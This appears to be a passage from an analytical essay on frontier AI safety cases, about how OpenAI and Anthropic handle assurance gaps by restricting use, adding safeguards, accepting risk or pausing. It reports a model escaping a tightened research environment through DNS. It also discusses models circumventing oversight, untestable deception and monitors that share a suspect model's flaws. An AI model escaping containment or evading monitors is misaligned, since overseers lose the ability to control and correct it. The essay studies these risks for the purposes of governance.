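Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess. Those questions would form an independent list of assurance deficits, which is probably the most valuable part of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects what readers can judge. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Altman pledged in September.

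Public authorities can also influence these decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses catastrophic risks under California's frontier AI law and systemic risks under the EU AI Act. The process applies to externally deployed models and covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. Most of the decisions described here concerned models that were still internal. In Florida, the attorney general asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight.

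### How the decisions compare with engineering practice

The insulin pump's engineers could change the design, restrict the pump's use, change the safety argument or gather more evidence. Neither company uses these labels, so matching their decisions to the four options is a matter of judgement.

| Decision | Closest engineering treatment | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Extra safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent | Change the design | Still open, but less likely to lead to harm |
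| Further cyber tests of Astra | Gather more evidence | Closed by counter-evidence |
| Advanced cyber functions for selected testers only | Restrict use | Safeguards still uncertain, but fewer people can exploit a weakness |
| Training without live internet access | Restrict use | Alignment still uncertain, but the model can reach less |
| Outside assessors at OpenAI | Change the argument by adding an independent source of evidence | Unknown until they report |

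Most of these decisions leave the gap open and reduce its effect, as a hardware timer would for the pump's dosing software. That is acceptable in principle, but a capable model, unlike the pump's software, might have both the ability and a reason to work out how its safeguard operates. A test of the safeguard against last year's model may therefore not apply to this year's. The escape through DNS happened about two months after OpenAI had begun tightening its research environment.

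### Does ACARP apply when no method exists?

ACARP weighs the cost of closing a gap against the effect of leaving it open, but nobody can estimate that cost when no method for closing the gap exists. If the cost is treated as infinite, it is out of proportion to any effect, and ACARP would be most lenient about the claims that developers understand least.

Part of this conclusion conflicts with Menon and colleagues' own rules, which require engineers to reduce the effect of an intolerable gap regardless of cost. This requirement makes sense even when no method exists for closing the gap, because a developer can still limit what the model has access to.

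ACARP is still useful for choosing between treatments that exist. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it monitors. It can compare that cost with the harm that monitoring might prevent, and judge whether spending a further 10% would add enough protection. A developer can also apply ACARP to research with an uncertain result. Suppose a £50 million programme has a 10% chance of producing a reliable test for deception, and the test would avoid an expected loss of £2 billion (these figures are also invented). The programme's expected benefit is £200 million, so the developer should pay for it, even though there is a 90% chance that it will spend the money and still have the gap.

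ACARP fails earlier, when a developer has to decide which class the gap belongs to. To decide, the developer needs some idea of how likely the claim is to be false and how bad the result would be. When nobody knows how to test whether a model is deceptive, that ignorance both creates the gap and prevents anyone from estimating its effect. A developer could call the gap "tolerable" in its safety case, and no reviewer could show otherwise.

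Anthropic's policy uses precautionary classification, treating a model as above a threshold unless the company has shown otherwise. A developer could similarly treat a gap without a method as intolerable until it has shown that the gap's effect is limited. This rule would not stop all frontier development, even though every alignment argument contains such a gap, because the effect depends on where the model is and what it can do. A deceptive model in a sealed data centre could do far less harm than the same model with access to a power company's network, and the developer can test the seal. The burden would be heavy only where the developer can rely on nothing but the model's alignment.

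### Restricting use, accepting the risk or stopping

Restriction helps because it replaces an untestable claim with a testable one. OpenAI cannot establish that a model would never try to reach the internet, but it can have other models look for a way out and fix whatever they find. Restrictions can also fail, as the DNS incident shows, and how well a search finds escape routes depends on the searchers' ability. Restriction is still the best first response when developers have no method for closing a gap, provided they decide in advance what conditions must be met to lift it, as with the delivery robot.

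A developer can reasonably accept the risk when the possible damage is limited and the developer pays for it. Thezvi applies this test to training accidents. He quotes Sean Heelan, who criticises OpenAI for assuming that its training must go ahead and that it need only try to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks OpenAI should train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other organisations. Thezvi would accept some interference if OpenAI could afford to compensate everyone affected and did so, but not if the damage could be unlimited. This distinction is sound, but to apply it a developer still has to estimate how bad the damage could be.

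Acceptance can also benefit people outside the company. OpenAI argues that models like Astra help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do. This is a good reason to give some defenders access, and OpenAI's staged release does that without offering the same functions to everyone.

Stopping is the right choice when the damage could be unlimited and every remaining safeguard depends on the unsupported claim. A monitor that is a copy of the suspect model would be one such safeguard. The strongest argument against stopping is that competitors may continue. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it could not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and says the decision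 was unrelated to any safety incident.

OpenAI proposed a remedy around the start of December 2026. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want common standards that require developers to show they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. A cautious company would lose less by stopping if every other company had to stop at the same point.

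The proposal leaves open who would enforce the standards and what role governments would have. Its suggested measure of capability is also weak. It relies mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them. A developer could therefore exceed a capability level without outsiders knowing, and never have to demonstrate that its safeguards are adequate.
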